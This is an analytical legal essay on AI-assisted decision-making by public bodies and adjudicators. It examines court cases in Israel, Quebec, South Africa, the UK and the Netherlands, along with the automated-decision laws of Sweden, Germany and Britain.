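Canfy-Steinitz thought the problem could extend to the authority's power to decide at all. She relied on *Filipovich v. Registrar of Companies*, a 1992 Israeli judgment, for the rule that an authority may not give up its discretion or delegate a power without express permission. Other countries have similar rules. An official may use software for help, as with a calculator, a database or a drafting tool. But if the software in effect makes the decision, the official may have given up their discretion, and part of the power may have passed to the private company that built the system. She said this "may in some cases" be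 unlawful, and offered Ramat Gan as an example.

The difference would matter if AI became very accurate. Sohlberg's objection to relying on AI alone applies while the systems still invent things, and he left open whether an authority could let a highly reliable system decide by itself. An objection based on delegation applies even when the answer is correct, so it is closer to the responsibility claim. Even so, Canfy-Steinitz accepted that technology might one day satisfy an authority's duties in ways nobody yet knows.

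She also doubted that a human signature would be enough. Citing Ben Green's criticism of human oversight, among other research, she warned of automation bias and its opposite, the irrational rejection of good advice. She suggested that a reviewer should understand the system's strengths and limits and have the competence and power to overrule it. The authority might also have to compare the system's results with similar human decisions over time. Before adopting a system, it should ask whether the decision is suitable for AI at all and whether the model is reliable enough. Human involvement might need to begin even earlier, during the system's design and training.

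These conditions suit a purpose-built system like Nevada's better than a public chatbot. If someone in Ramat Gan's education department opened ChatGPT in a browser, the city had no part in designing it and may not have known anyone was using it. The most important condition there was checking the substance, which required little technical skill because looking for the circular would have exposed the error.

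### A decision about costs, not a ban

Israeli media and lawyers sometimes described the judgment more broadly than the judges did. NEWSru.co.il's headline, *Верховный суд запретил государству делегировать ИИ принятие решений по обращениям граждан*, says the court banned the state from delegating decisions about citizens' requests to AI, but the article attributes the point about delegation to Canfy-Steinitz, as something that may apply in certain cases. In law.co.il's *Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI* (2026), lawyers present transparency and human oversight as new duties whose logic might extend to private companies, though they acknowledge that Israeli law doesn't yet require disclosure.

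The three judges unanimously allowed the appeal on the terms of Sohlberg's judgment, deciding that the city must pay costs for its unchecked use of AI. The third judge, Ofer Grosskopf, simply agreed, so the theory of unlawful delegation is Canfy-Steinitz's alone. Sohlberg wrote that an authority may not base a decision solely, or almost solely, on unchecked AI output, but he offered this as an initial insight and noted that the appeal concerned only costs. He also said that authorities should not avoid AI, and that "the opposite is true."

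An Israeli city would still be unwise to ignore these remarks, because they indicate how the court might rule when someone directly challenges an AI-assisted decision.

### Interns and a lawyer

The city's lawyer told the Supreme Court that any mistake in the quotations happened because interns had helped. Sohlberg did not decide whether this was true because, he wrote, a lawyer who signs a court document is responsible for it, whether the mistake came from a person or a machine. He considered making the lawyer pay costs personally but decided against it "this time." NEWSru.co.il's *Суд обязал адвоката выплатить 5000 шекелей за придуманные ИИ прецеденты* (2026) reports that in December a court ordered another lawyer to pay 5,000 shekels personally, holding that an apology could reduce the amount but not remove the liability.

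After the judgment, the city gave Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, a different explanation. Its first inquiry had found that the lawyer handling the case wrote and filed the response without the approval of the city's legal adviser, contrary to procedure. The city said it took the judgment seriously and would begin an internal process against her. This may explain how a false citation reached the Supreme Court. But Sohlberg had imposed the 30,000 shekels mainly for the city's earlier dealings with the father. In its statement, the city didn't say who had written the letter of May 2025 or why nobody answered when his lawyer asked about the circular.

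## Quebec, South Africa, London and Gelderland: what an adjudicator may hand to a chatbot

In the Ramat Gan case, one Israeli justice suggested that officials who let software decide may have unlawfully given up their power. A month later, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's decision on much the same ground. The arbitrator was ruling on a dispute between a care home and a health authority, not sitting on a city tribunal, but the judge drew on rules that also bind public officials.

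### The one who decides must hear

The legal maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* means that someone who holds a delegated power can't delegate it further. When a legislature gives a zoning board the power to grant variances, it has chosen that board, so the board can't let a consultant grant them instead.

According to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, Canadian courts presume that the holder of a power must exercise it personally unless a statute expressly or implicitly permits delegation. Even then, the delegation must come with standards that limit what the delegate may do. The presumption doesn't cover purely administrative work or tasks that need no significant discretion or judgment.

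Under a rule like this, software could send out the hearing notices in Revere or check that an application includes a stamped plot plan, but it could not decide whether a garage would do substantial harm to the public good. Summarising the objections is harder to classify because it looks like clerical work, yet a wrong summary can decide a case, as it did with Denver's paving charges.

American law has a related requirement. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum rates for firms that traded livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence or their arguments, and knew only what his staff had told him. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear," because the law required a full hearing, and that the firms were therefore entitled to try to prove their allegations.

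The Court took "hear" to mean that the Secretary had to consider the evidence himself, though an examiner could take it and staff could sift and analyse it. In 1941, in a later round of the same dispute, the Court held that the Secretary should not have had to testify about how he reached his decision, which made a failure to consider the evidence hard to prove.

*Morgan* therefore allows an official considerable help. A language model that sorts a long transcript is doing work the Court allowed subordinates to do. It is less clear how much the official still has to consider if the model also writes the findings.

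### Five authorities that did not exist

The Quebec judgment is the Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care home claimed about $1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for a period between 2019 and 2022 when it had beds available but no residents. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under a national agreement, the care home or its association then had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. The association sent one in August 2024. In July 2025 an arbitrator heard both sides for half a day on whether the notice was too late, and a month later he ruled that it was.

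His own reasoning relied on one article and four decisions. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers he gave for three court rulings led to unrelated cases. The fourth decision, supposedly an arbitrator's award about a hospital, did not exist either. He had cited it to show that a contract could set a 30-day limit. A real ruling with a similar number did concern a 30-day limit, but a statute had set it.

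The health authority argued that without expert evidence the court should not conclude that the arbitrator had used AI. Judge Martin Sheehan replied that he needed only to find it more likely than not. Every source behind the arbitrator's reasoning was fictitious, so Sheehan held that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning.

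The judgment is weakest where it infers from the false citations that the arbitrator delegated his decision. Five invented references are strong evidence that a chatbot supplied them, but weaker evidence that it chose the result. An arbitrator who had already decided that the notice was late could have asked for authorities to support him, as an official in Ramat Gan may have done. Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (2026) is more careful and describes the authorities as "likely" generated by AI.

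The arbitrator's result may also have been lawful. The care home had argued that the 90-day limit was invalid because it cut short the three years that Quebec law allows for a contract claim. Judge Sheehan rejected this argument before considering the use of AI. He cited a real Court of Appeal ruling that upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction dispute. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator, who could dismiss the claim again and cite real law, but might not, because another arbitrator had apparently decided the same issue differently.

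### Why the arbitrator had to write the reasons

A Quebec court can annul an award for a serious departure from the agreed procedure, but not merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. Judge Sheehan therefore had to explain why handing the reasons to a chatbot was a procedural fault, and he relied on four grounds.

The judge reasoned that the parties had selected this arbitrator from a list of ten names and were entitled to expect that he alone would decide. The judge also considered the purpose of written reasons. Quebec's Court of Appeal had observed that people with judicial duties often discover that a first impression is wrong only when they try to justify it. Reasons also help the parties understand the decision and work out what to do next.

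The judge drew the same conclusion from the arbitrator's duty to keep his deliberations secret, which is meant to ensure that an award reflects only the arbitrator's opinion. The judge also thought that delegation would damage public confidence in arbitration.

The judgment allows an arbitrator to use researchers, clerks, help with translation and citations, lawyers' notes and conversations with colleagues, as long as nobody else takes control of the reasons. The health authority cited earlier cases in which the Federal Court had rejected challenges to decisions made with Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that shows Canadian immigration officers an applicant's information in a convenient form. But Judge Sheehan noted that the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision.

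In a passage more about knowledge than responsibility, the judge wrote that computer programs follow a fixed logic to a predetermined result, and that AI generally can't take account of community values or the individual characteristics of the parties. This describes Gothenburg's school program fairly well but a language model poorly, because a language model's answer can change when the prompt describes different circumstances. Posner and Saran also found that GPT-5 could apply a flexible legal standard correctly in at least one kind of case. The annulment didn't depend on this passage, since the arbitrator only had to decide whether a notice was late.

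The judge also left room for another award to survive if AI had played a minor part in it or if the issue were less important. He did not decide what should happen in an appeal or a judicial review, the usual ways to challenge a public body. A court might then uphold a correct or reasonable decision despite the procedural fault. But someone challenging a city could argue that reasons based on fictitious law are unreasonable, an argument that isn't available against an arbitrator's award.

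### A disciplinary hearing in Matjhabeng

Three months later, South Africa's Labour Court dealt with similar citations in a municipal hearing without deciding whether AI had produced them. Three employees of Matjhabeng Local Municipality had faced misconduct charges since March 2021. As Hugo and Poshodi (2026) recount in *Ghost authorities*, the two sides settled a procedural dispute in October 2024, and the municipality did nothing more until 2025. The employees argued that the municipality had lost the right to discipline them by missing deadlines in a collective agreement.

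The hearing's chairperson rejected this argument and cited four authorities. Two did not exist, and he had misrepresented a third. The municipality suggested that he must have had other cases in mind, but Judge Allen-Yaman dismissed this because nobody should have to guess which ruling a decision-maker meant to cite.

According to ITWeb (2026), a South African technology news site, the judge said that the source of the errors was still unknown. If an AI assistant had generated the citations, the ruling could not stand. If the errors were the chairperson's own, he had missed his chance to explain them when the employees asked him to step down. Either way, there was *prima facie* evidence, meaning enough to call for an answer, that he had not properly applied his mind to the law.

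The South African approach is easier on the person challenging a decision than Quebec's. The employees had to show that the citations were false and that the chairperson had not explained them, which they could do without access to his computer. Charlotta Kronblad, by contrast, lost in Gothenburg because the court expected her to prove how the city had used a program whose code she had never seen. But the South African approach still depends on a visible error, so a chairperson who copied a chatbot's reasoning along with genuine citations would have had nothing to explain.

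The court halted the disciplinary hearing until the employees' separate challenge to the chairperson's rulings is over, and made no order on costs. It did not overturn those rulings or clear the employees. By then the charges were more than five years old, so the false citations had delayed an answer for the municipality as well as the employees. Polity's *Competent presiding officers important for tightrope stability* (2026) cited the case in late August as a warning to employers. No result of the challenge seems to have appeared by early October.

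Judge Allen-Yaman also cited a July 2026 ruling by the Supreme Court of India. As Hugo and Poshodi describe it, a judgment that relies on invented material must be set aside, whereas Judge Sheehan would weigh how much the material mattered. The Indian rule is simpler and gives decision-makers a stronger reason to check their citations, but it could also force people to repeat a long case because of one false reference that did not affect the result.

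### A tax judge's summaries

Other people discovered the false citations in Quebec and Matjhabeng, but Judge Christopher McNall volunteered that he had used AI in the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). The case involved eleven appeals over British capital gains tax, with about £15 million at stake, but he had to decide only which documents the tax authority, HMRC, should hand over. He decided this on the papers, without a hearing, because the parties had agreed to it. According to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, McNall is a part-time judge and a barrister at chambers in Manchester.

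He used AI mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with the tool. He thought the case suitable because the parties had put their whole positions in writing and he had no witnesses to hear or honesty to judge. Judge Sheehan had warned that an AI tool may store confidential information and reveal it to other users. That risk depends on the product, and the judiciary's guidance directed judges to a version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat that keeps what they enter private.

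Summarizing a record can still change the outcome if the summary leaves out a detail that matters. McNall doubted that HMRC had searched its files properly, partly because the taxpayers had eight documents for 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list and quoted letters from 2009 and 2011 that seemed to contradict HMRC's case. He ordered a new search and, departing from the usual rule, told HMRC to disclose documents even if they harmed its position. A summary that read only "the taxpayers consider the search inadequate" would have been true but would have omitted his reasons for the order. The headings in Tucson could have hidden a resident's evidence in the same way.

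McNall could check for such omissions because the material was limited to five sets of submissions and their enclosures. A Nevada referee with a transcript of a five-hour hearing has far more to compare. The parties could also spot omissions, since they knew their own arguments and could ask for permission to appeal if the decision ignored one. But they saw only the decision, not the summaries, so they couldn't tell which documents McNall had read in full.

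### Solar panels in Gelderland

A year earlier, a Dutch judge had used ChatGPT to supply facts. In a case decided by the district court of Gelderland on 7 June 2024, a homeowner said that his neighbours' roof extension had made his solar panels 77 per cent less profitable. According to van Duin and Rietveld (2025) in *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter*, the judge estimated the damage partly with ChatGPT, which helped supply the average life of solar panels and the average price of electricity. It also helped the judge find that damaged insulation could not be reused.

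Such figures can change an award considerably. Suppose that panels which would have produced 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year lose 77 per cent of that, or 2,310. (These numbers are invented, apart from the percentage, and the sum ignores inflation and interest.) The loss is then:

*lost electricity per year × price × remaining years*

| Price per kilowatt-hour | 15 years left | 20 years left |
|---|---|---|
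| €0.30 | €10,395 | €13,860 |
| €0.40 | €13,860 | €18,480 |

All four combinations might look reasonable to a judge who knows little about solar power, but the highest award is almost 80 per cent higher than the lowest.

CMS's *Dutch lower court uses GenAI in a ruling*, a law firm's summary of the case, describes the price as the current one. ChatGPT was a poor source for a current price because, as Van Duin and Rietveld point out, it could not search the internet at the time and could offer only what it had learned from older text. The lifespan of a typical panel was safer to ask about because it changes more slowly. ChatGPT might also know whether people usually reuse damaged insulation, but it could not know the condition of this building's insulation unless someone described it.

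Some Dutch lawyers compared the judge's use of a chatbot to looking something up on Google, and thought it acceptable if the parties had been able to discuss the result. Van Duin and Rietveld disagree. A chatbot's answer is not an original source that anyone can verify, so they see little point in asking the parties to comment on it, especially if the parties aren't told which version and prompt the judge used.

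They are right that comments don't turn the answer into evidence. But inviting comments would still have been useful, because the homeowner could have produced the panels' warranty and the neighbours could have produced an electricity tariff. Published accounts don't establish whether the parties had that opportunity before the judgment. If they did not, the figures raise the same problem as a board member's web search after a hearing has closed.

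Van Duin and Rietveld go further and call chatbots unsuitable for fact-finding by definition. Their warning was fair for chatbots without search. A newer tool that links to official energy prices can be a good way to find them, but the judge should then give the parties the official figures and can disregard the chatbot's answer.

McNall could check each summary against papers he already had, because the AI tool was condensing the record rather than adding to it. ChatGPT's estimate of a solar panel's life was an addition, so the Dutch judge needed another source to check it, and a judge who has such a source doesn't need the estimate.

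Law is a partial exception, because adjudicators may normally look up legal authorities that the parties didn't mention. Anyone can check a published ruling afterwards, as the lawyers in Quebec did. But the parties would have caught the invented rulings sooner if the arbitrator had listed his authorities and invited comments before he decided.

### If the tool made no mistakes

Because these cases involve errors, it is easy to object to AI without saying whether the objection is about accuracy or responsibility. If a tool always found the right law, summarised the record perfectly and reached the correct result whenever there was one, some of Judge Sheehan's grounds would hold up better than others. Some of them also apply only loosely to public hearings.

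| Ground | With a perfectly accurate tool | In a public hearing |
|---|---|---|
| The parties chose the arbitrator | Still applies, unless they agree to use the tool | The legislature chose the decision-maker |
| Writing reasons exposes mistakes | No mistakes left to expose | The same |
| Reasons explain the decision to the parties | The tool could explain it | The same |
| Deliberation is secret | Depends on who can see the data, and on whether software counts as an outsider | Many American boards deliberate in public |
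| The public must have confidence | Depends on what people come to trust | The same |

The first ground is the most secure because it doesn't depend on accuracy. If two parties choose an arbitrator, or a legislature chooses a zoning board, someone else can't take over just because they would decide better. This only partly supports the responsibility claim, because the rule forbids officials to hand over a power without permission but gives a legislature no reason to refuse that permission. Sweden, Germany and the United Kingdom have all passed laws that allow some automated decisions.

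Public confidence is a less reliable reason to restrict AI tools. Judge Sheehan reasonably feared that people would distrust a decision they thought an opaque machine had made, but he offered no evidence of how many would. People might come to prefer a tool with a proven record to a board like Hanover's, which misread its own ordinance, and public confidence would then be a reason to use the tool.

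Judge Sheehan also quotes the legal scholar Richard Re, who argues that a court must justify its own decisions and that a justification from a party or commentator is no substitute. On this view, writing reasons does more than catch mistakes, so even a perfect tool would not remove the need for a person to do it, and an official who signs a flawless text has still left part of the job undone. The practical test is whether the official could answer a question about the text. Kingsland's city manager could not always explain a rule in an ordinance that ChatGPT had helped him write, and a referee who approves a ruling without working through it could have the same problem.

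Writing the sentences is probably not the essential part of an adjudicator's work. The Quebec judgment allows others to help with drafting, and van Duin and Rietveld report that the Dutch judiciary's own AI strategy lists drafting and summarising judgments among the opportunities AI offers. They also disclose that they used ChatGPT to improve the wording of their article. In each case a person can still choose the findings and the grounds.

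Letting a chatbot choose the reasons for a decision matters more in some cases than in others. If a notice arrived about two and a half years after a 90-day deadline had passed, the reasons largely follow from the dates and the agreement. A close dispute over a variance may have no correct answer, so even a perfect tool could not find one. Board members who let the tool choose their reasons in such a case have let it make much of the decision, even if they vote on the result themselves.

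Nevada's system fits *Morgan* fairly well if the referee really considers the evidence, because the referee holds the hearing and must approve the ruling. It fits the Quebec judgment less well, because the software proposes both the result and the reasons. The Secretary in *Morgan* had allegedly decided without hearing the case. The Quebec arbitrator heard the parties but, in the judge's view, then left the decision to a machine. A referee who approves drafts too quickly would also be leaving the decision to a machine.

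Better tools would also make the rule harder to enforce. The care home's main evidence was the list of authorities that nobody could find. If all five had been real and relevant, its lawyers would have had little reason to suspect a chatbot, and the arbitrator's duty of secrecy would have made it difficult to ask. Even if he had admitted using one, the court might have let the award stand, because Quebec courts don't annul an award over a minor irregularity that could not have affected the result. A party who complained about a perfect tool would struggle to show that it had changed anything. Unless adjudicators disclose their use of AI voluntarily, as McNall did, or the law requires them to, most people would never learn that they had anything to challenge.

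## Sweden, Germany and the United Kingdom: where the law lets software decide

The Quebec arbitrator had no permission to let a machine decide, but the Swedish, German and British parliaments have allowed it for some decisions. Their laws are the main counter-example to the responsibility claim, because they allow a public body to answer for a decision that no official made.

### Trelleborg's monthly applications

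In 2017, Trelleborg, a Swedish city of about 40,000 people, started letting a program decide some applications for social assistance, before it clearly had permission to do so. Swedish municipalities pay this assistance to people who can't support themselves, and recipients reapply every month. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation* (2020), the city called the program Ernst and introduced it as a digital co-worker. The program followed fixed rules, like Gothenburg's school program, and was not a language model.

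First-time applicants met a caseworker. After that, they could enter their income and expenses online each month. The program compared the figures with the previous month's and with tax, income and student loan records from a database covering seven agencies. It decided the application if little had changed, and passed it to a caseworker if the person's situation had changed significantly.

*Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making*, a 2019 case study by Ranerup and Henriksen, found that caseworkers also handled refusals. By August 2017 the program was processing about 70 per cent of applications with caseworkers' help and deciding 41 per cent of those itself, or roughly 29 per cent of all applications. Slides by Schlyter (2018), who worked for the municipality, show the program deciding and paying a similar share each month, between 26 and 37 per cent.

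AlgorithmWatch reports that the program took less than a minute to make decisions that could once have taken two days. But Ranerup and Henriksen cite a municipal report that in 2015, before the program decided any applications for assistance, 97 per cent of applicants already got a decision within a day. Online forms and a reorganised office had therefore removed most of the waiting, and the program's main benefit was probably the staff time it saved.

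### Lower spending and missing applicants

Trelleborg's spending on social assistance fell 11 per cent, from 39.2 million kronor in 2016 to 34.9 million in 2017, according to Schlyter's slides. The number of people who left assistance for work or study rose from 369 to 450. These changes can't all be attributed to the program, because the city had also moved the work to its labour market agency, which called every applicant to a meeting about finding a job. Lower spending could also mean either that more people had wages or that some people in need got less.

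Ranerup and Henriksen's study can't settle this, because they interviewed two politicians, four managers and two caseworkers, but no applicants. One caseworker said staff avoided telling people that a robot managed their application: "We say that it is read automatically." A manager did not know how many residents realised that a robot made decisions.

Lupita Svensson, a social work researcher at Lund University, told AlgorithmWatch that turning the law into code changes what financial aid is, because caseworkers can no longer make the same individual assessments. Municipalities told her that their programs followed the social workers' own processes, which she thought risked copying existing prejudices. The social workers' union, whose members were worried about the Trelleborg model, partly funded her report on it (Svensson, 2019). The funding is a reason to read the report with some care,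 but not to dismiss her point about individual assessments, which applies whenever a rule replaces a judgment.

The journalist Freddi Ramel obtained Trelleborg's code after an administrative court of appeal held that it was an official document, rejecting the municipality's argument that it was a trade secret. Charlotta Kronblad, who sued Gothenburg, never got to see the code in her case. Trelleborg's code had 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files, and nobody had removed the names and social security numbers of about 250 people. AlgorithmWatch could reconstruct only a tentative decision tree from the files. A union economist who had spent over a year asking how the program worked said that having the code changed nothing.

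### Officials who only signed

The municipality of Kungsbacka adopted Trelleborg's model in 2018, and 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest. Applicants complained to the national care inspectorate, Inspektionen för vård och omsorg (2020), which examined 13 cases. Six contained no investigation of the person's needs, and four relied on investigations dated between 2009 and 2014. None of the files for the six households with children contained information about the children's needs. Two files mentioned violence but contained no sign that staff had asked about it or offered help. Some applicants never received a decision, so they could not appeal.

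These are serious failures to learn about personal circumstances, but software did not make the decisions. According to AlgorithmWatch, Kungsbacka had still not introduced full automation in early 2020. Caseworkers there decided applications, usually without meeting the applicants, some of whom told the inspectors that the caseworker only signed. Officials signed every decision, but this didn't lead anyone to ask about a child. In Trelleborg, applicants at least met a caseworker before the program was used.

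Most municipalities that automated this work still had a person make the final decision. Score (2021), a Stockholm research centre, counts 17 municipalities using such a program by the end of 2019 and describes the program as proposing a decision. A survey cited by AlgorithmWatch found only one municipality, Trelleborg, where software made the decision. Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance* describes a project on how such proposals affect approval rates and applicants. The Trelleborg study lacks evidence on these effects.

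### Sweden's law of 2022

According to AlgorithmWatch, every other body that had assessed Trelleborg's practice thought it unlawful. Swedish state agencies could automate decisions from 2018, but a municipal committee, the group of politicians in charge of an area such as schools, could delegate its powers only to people. Since 1 July 2022, the Local Government Act has also let a committee delegate a decision or group of decisions to "an automated decision function".

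The Swedish government's bill *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (Regeringen, 2022) explains that a committee is responsible for a program's decisions just as it is for an employee's. Before delegating, the committee must assess the risks and make sure that the program can decide lawfully. Afterwards it must monitor the results. It can take back a single case before the decision is made, or withdraw the delegation. A written decision normally names whoever made it. *Automatiserat beslutsfattande och ny lag om proportionella val i kommuner och regioner* (2022), a circular from the municipalities' association, Sveriges Kommuner och Regioner, explains that an automated decision need not name anyone, because no person made it.

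The government deliberately did not define the permitted technology, so the Act's wording could cover a language model. But automated decisions must still meet the ordinary requirements for proper investigation and clear, individual reasons. In its bill, the government describes automation as most suitable where clear rules determine when to grant an application and the applicant supplies all the information. It expects most systems to approve straightforward applications and send the rest to staff, much as Trelleborg's did. This protects applicants from automatic refusal, although those approved automatically could still receive too little money.

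The bill and the circular treat distance differently. The bill suggests that a case may suit automation if it depends on a given condition, such as where someone lives or how far away something is. The circular treats the need to assess those same conditions as a reason not to automate. The Gothenburg example partly supports both positions, since a computer can easily measure a distance, but someone has to choose the right kind of distance. Sundsvalls kommun's *Automatiserade beslut för elevresor* (2022) describes a municipality preparing to automate decisions on school travel within weeks of the change in the law.

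The permission has wide exceptions. Full councils can't use it, because their decisions are mostly political. Committees may not automate decisions that nobody can appeal, or decisions about public procurement. The current list, in Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (2023), also excludes decisions that people can challenge only through a legality review. The Gothenburg court used this limited type of review when it annulled two school placements in 2024. A Swedish city therefore probably may not let a program decide such placements, even though the 2022 law seems to allow it.

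Social assistance is not on the list, because people can appeal those decisions in the ordinary way. Even so, according to the circular, the legal duty to let children express their views is an obstacle to automation. That would rule out automating some of the decisions in which Kungsbacka's staff had overlooked children.

Parliament did little to settle two disputes about openness and control. Several bodies that the government consulted, including the Parliamentary Ombudsman, wanted access to source code and algorithms, but the government considered this a matter for broader legislation. The motion *med anledning av prop. 2021/22:125 Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (Enström, 2022), submitted on behalf of the opposition Moderate Party, proposed that the full council should approve any delegation to software. A parliamentary committee recommended rejecting the motion (Riksdagen, 2022),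 and the Act lets each municipal committee decide for itself whether to delegate.

### A German fee and a hardship waiver

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is freedom to choose between outcomes, while a margin of assessment is freedom to judge whether a legal condition is met, a judgment that courts review only in part. Ludwigs and Velling date the section to 1 January 2017, and Guckelberger (2024) notes in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that most German states have since adopted it.

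The public broadcasting charge is an example of the first condition. A provision published on Bavaria's legal website, *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets broadcasters issue notices about the charge fully automatically, again only where no discretion or margin of assessment exists.

Suppose a German city charges €50 a year for a resident's parking permit, and a legal provision allows automated notices. The table compares the fee with three possible rules for waiving it.

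| Rule | Discretion or margin of assessment? | May software decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Every permit holder pays €50 | No | Yes |
| The city may waive the fee in cases of hardship | Discretion | No |
| The city must waive the fee if it would cause undue hardship | No discretion, and usually no margin | Possibly |
| The city must waive the fee for anyone on housing benefit | No | Yes |

The third rule requires someone to judge what counts as undue hardship, but German courts normally decide the meaning of such terms for themselves and accept a margin of assessment only in limited areas, such as marking exams. Section 35a might therefore allow automation even though the decision takes judgment. The authority would still have to investigate the facts, and a program given only an address and a number plate could hardly do so.

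The fourth rule solves the problem by replacing the judgment with a list, since a database can confirm who receives housing benefit. But a resident who gets no benefit and has just paid for a funeral would have to pay the fee, while under the second or third rule an official could have listened to her. Svensson makes the same complaint about Swedish social assistance. A legislature can make almost any decision fit for automation if it is willing to stop considering some circumstances. It can also combine the rules, so that software grants the waiver to people on housing benefit and an official considers everyone else.

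Guckelberger explains that German tax and social law have their own provisions, separate from section 35a, which allow fully automated decisions as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority therefore decides which cases need a person. Section 35a applies only to procedures without any human part in them, so it does not cover a program that only advises an official. *Germany* (2026), a law journal article, also separates full automation from decision support.

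Sweden and Germany must also prepare for the European Union's AI Act. Its duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Britain's safeguards and the gap beside them

British data protection law used to prohibit most decisions that a computer made alone and that seriously affected a person. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced this general ban with permission subject to safeguards (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The change took full effect on 5 February 2026.

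The new Article 22C of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) covers decisions that rely at least partly on personal data, have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and are made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, Article 22B forbids full automation unless the person explicitly consents or the law provides for it on grounds of substantial public interest. A council would therefore find it harder to automate decisions about disabled parking badges than about ordinary parking permits.

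The British test depends on whether a person took part and how sensitive the data were, while the German test depends on whether the decision left any choice. Article 22C doesn't itself allow a council to hand a discretionary power to software. Whether the council may do so depends on the law that grants the power. Article 22C also protects only individuals, so a company like the one that ran Hanover's recovery home would have no rights under it.

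People lose these rights when an official becomes properly involved:

| What the official does | Meaningful human involvement? | Article 22C safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: software refuses the application | No | Yes |
| Clicks "approve" without reading the file | Probably not | Probably |
| Reads the file and the software's advice, then agrees | Yes | No |

The second row matters because an authority can't escape the safeguards just by adding a signature. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, warns against token reviews and advises that a competent person carry out each review promptly and carefully. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The data protection regulator, the ICO, has published draft guidance, including *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026).

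Extra protection is reasonable when nobody has looked at a person's case, but the third row can leave someone worse informed than the first. If a careful official relies on a wrong summary or score, the person has no right under Article 22C to learn about the automated part or to ask someone else to look again. The person also cannot easily tell which row applies, because that depends on what the official did before signing.

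LOTI and Shoosmiths point out that many decisions outside the special rules are still subject to duties of transparency and human review under other law. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines these tools under human rights, equality and data protection law, and under public law, the law on how authorities use their powers. Public law may offer the most help with a flawed recommendation, through a fifty-year-old judgment about school places.

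### What an official must find out

In 1976 the council of Tameside, near Manchester, was about to replace its grammar schools, which selected pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools that took everyone. The education secretary had approved the plan. Then a local election brought in a new council that wanted to keep the grammar schools. It had little time to select pupils for the autumn, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary could intervene only if the council was acting unreasonably. He decided that it was and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

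The House of Lords ruled against the minister. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) recounts that Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had addressed the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them. Although he was an accountable official and had made the decision personally, he acted unlawfully because he had not found out enough about conditions in one town.

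The duty to inquire is limited. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, a court held that the choice of inquiries is mainly the authority's. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The missing information must therefore be important enough to make the decision irrational. In a later case, a court added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more it needs relevant information.

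Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, this duty should cover the tool as well as the facts of the case. An official who relies heavily on a recommendation would need grounds for thinking the system suitable and reliable. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, agrees that AI should make the duty more demanding, but doubts that the usual test of irrationality is strict enough. He suggests that courts review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an official relies on the tool, the more a rational decision depends on information about it.

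The difference between Craig's and Huq's approaches would matter only in some cases. Suppose a British council uses a tool to recommend which children get free school transport, and officials nearly always agree with it. If headteachers have warned that the tool ignores a river and nobody has looked into it, as in Gothenburg, the council could lose under either approach. If nobody has complained and the supplier has tested the tool well in other towns, the council could argue that a local test was desirable but not essential. Craig's approach would allow a judge to examine that argument closely, while under Huq's the result would depend on how central the judge thought the missing test was, which leaves councils with less guidance on how much testing is enough.

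Huq's approach is easier to adopt because it needs no new legal test, and it would reward authorities that check their tools. It would also apply if a British tribunal ever had Nevada's problem of a referee who approves drafts without knowing how often they are wrong. But neither approach would require an authority to tell people that it had used AI. They would have to find that out and bring a court case before a judge could consider whether anyone had tested the tool.

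### Accountability without someone deciding each case

The Swedish law assumes that an institution can be accountable for decisions that none of its members made. Politicians choose the program and answer for its rules, auditors check the results, and courts hear appeals. This has advantages over relying on the official who signs. A program applies the same rule to everyone, so one correction can fix hundreds of cases. Its code can be evidence, at least if a court orders its release, as in Ramel's case. An official who lacks the time or willingness to examine a case gives little protection, as people in Kungsbacka learned.

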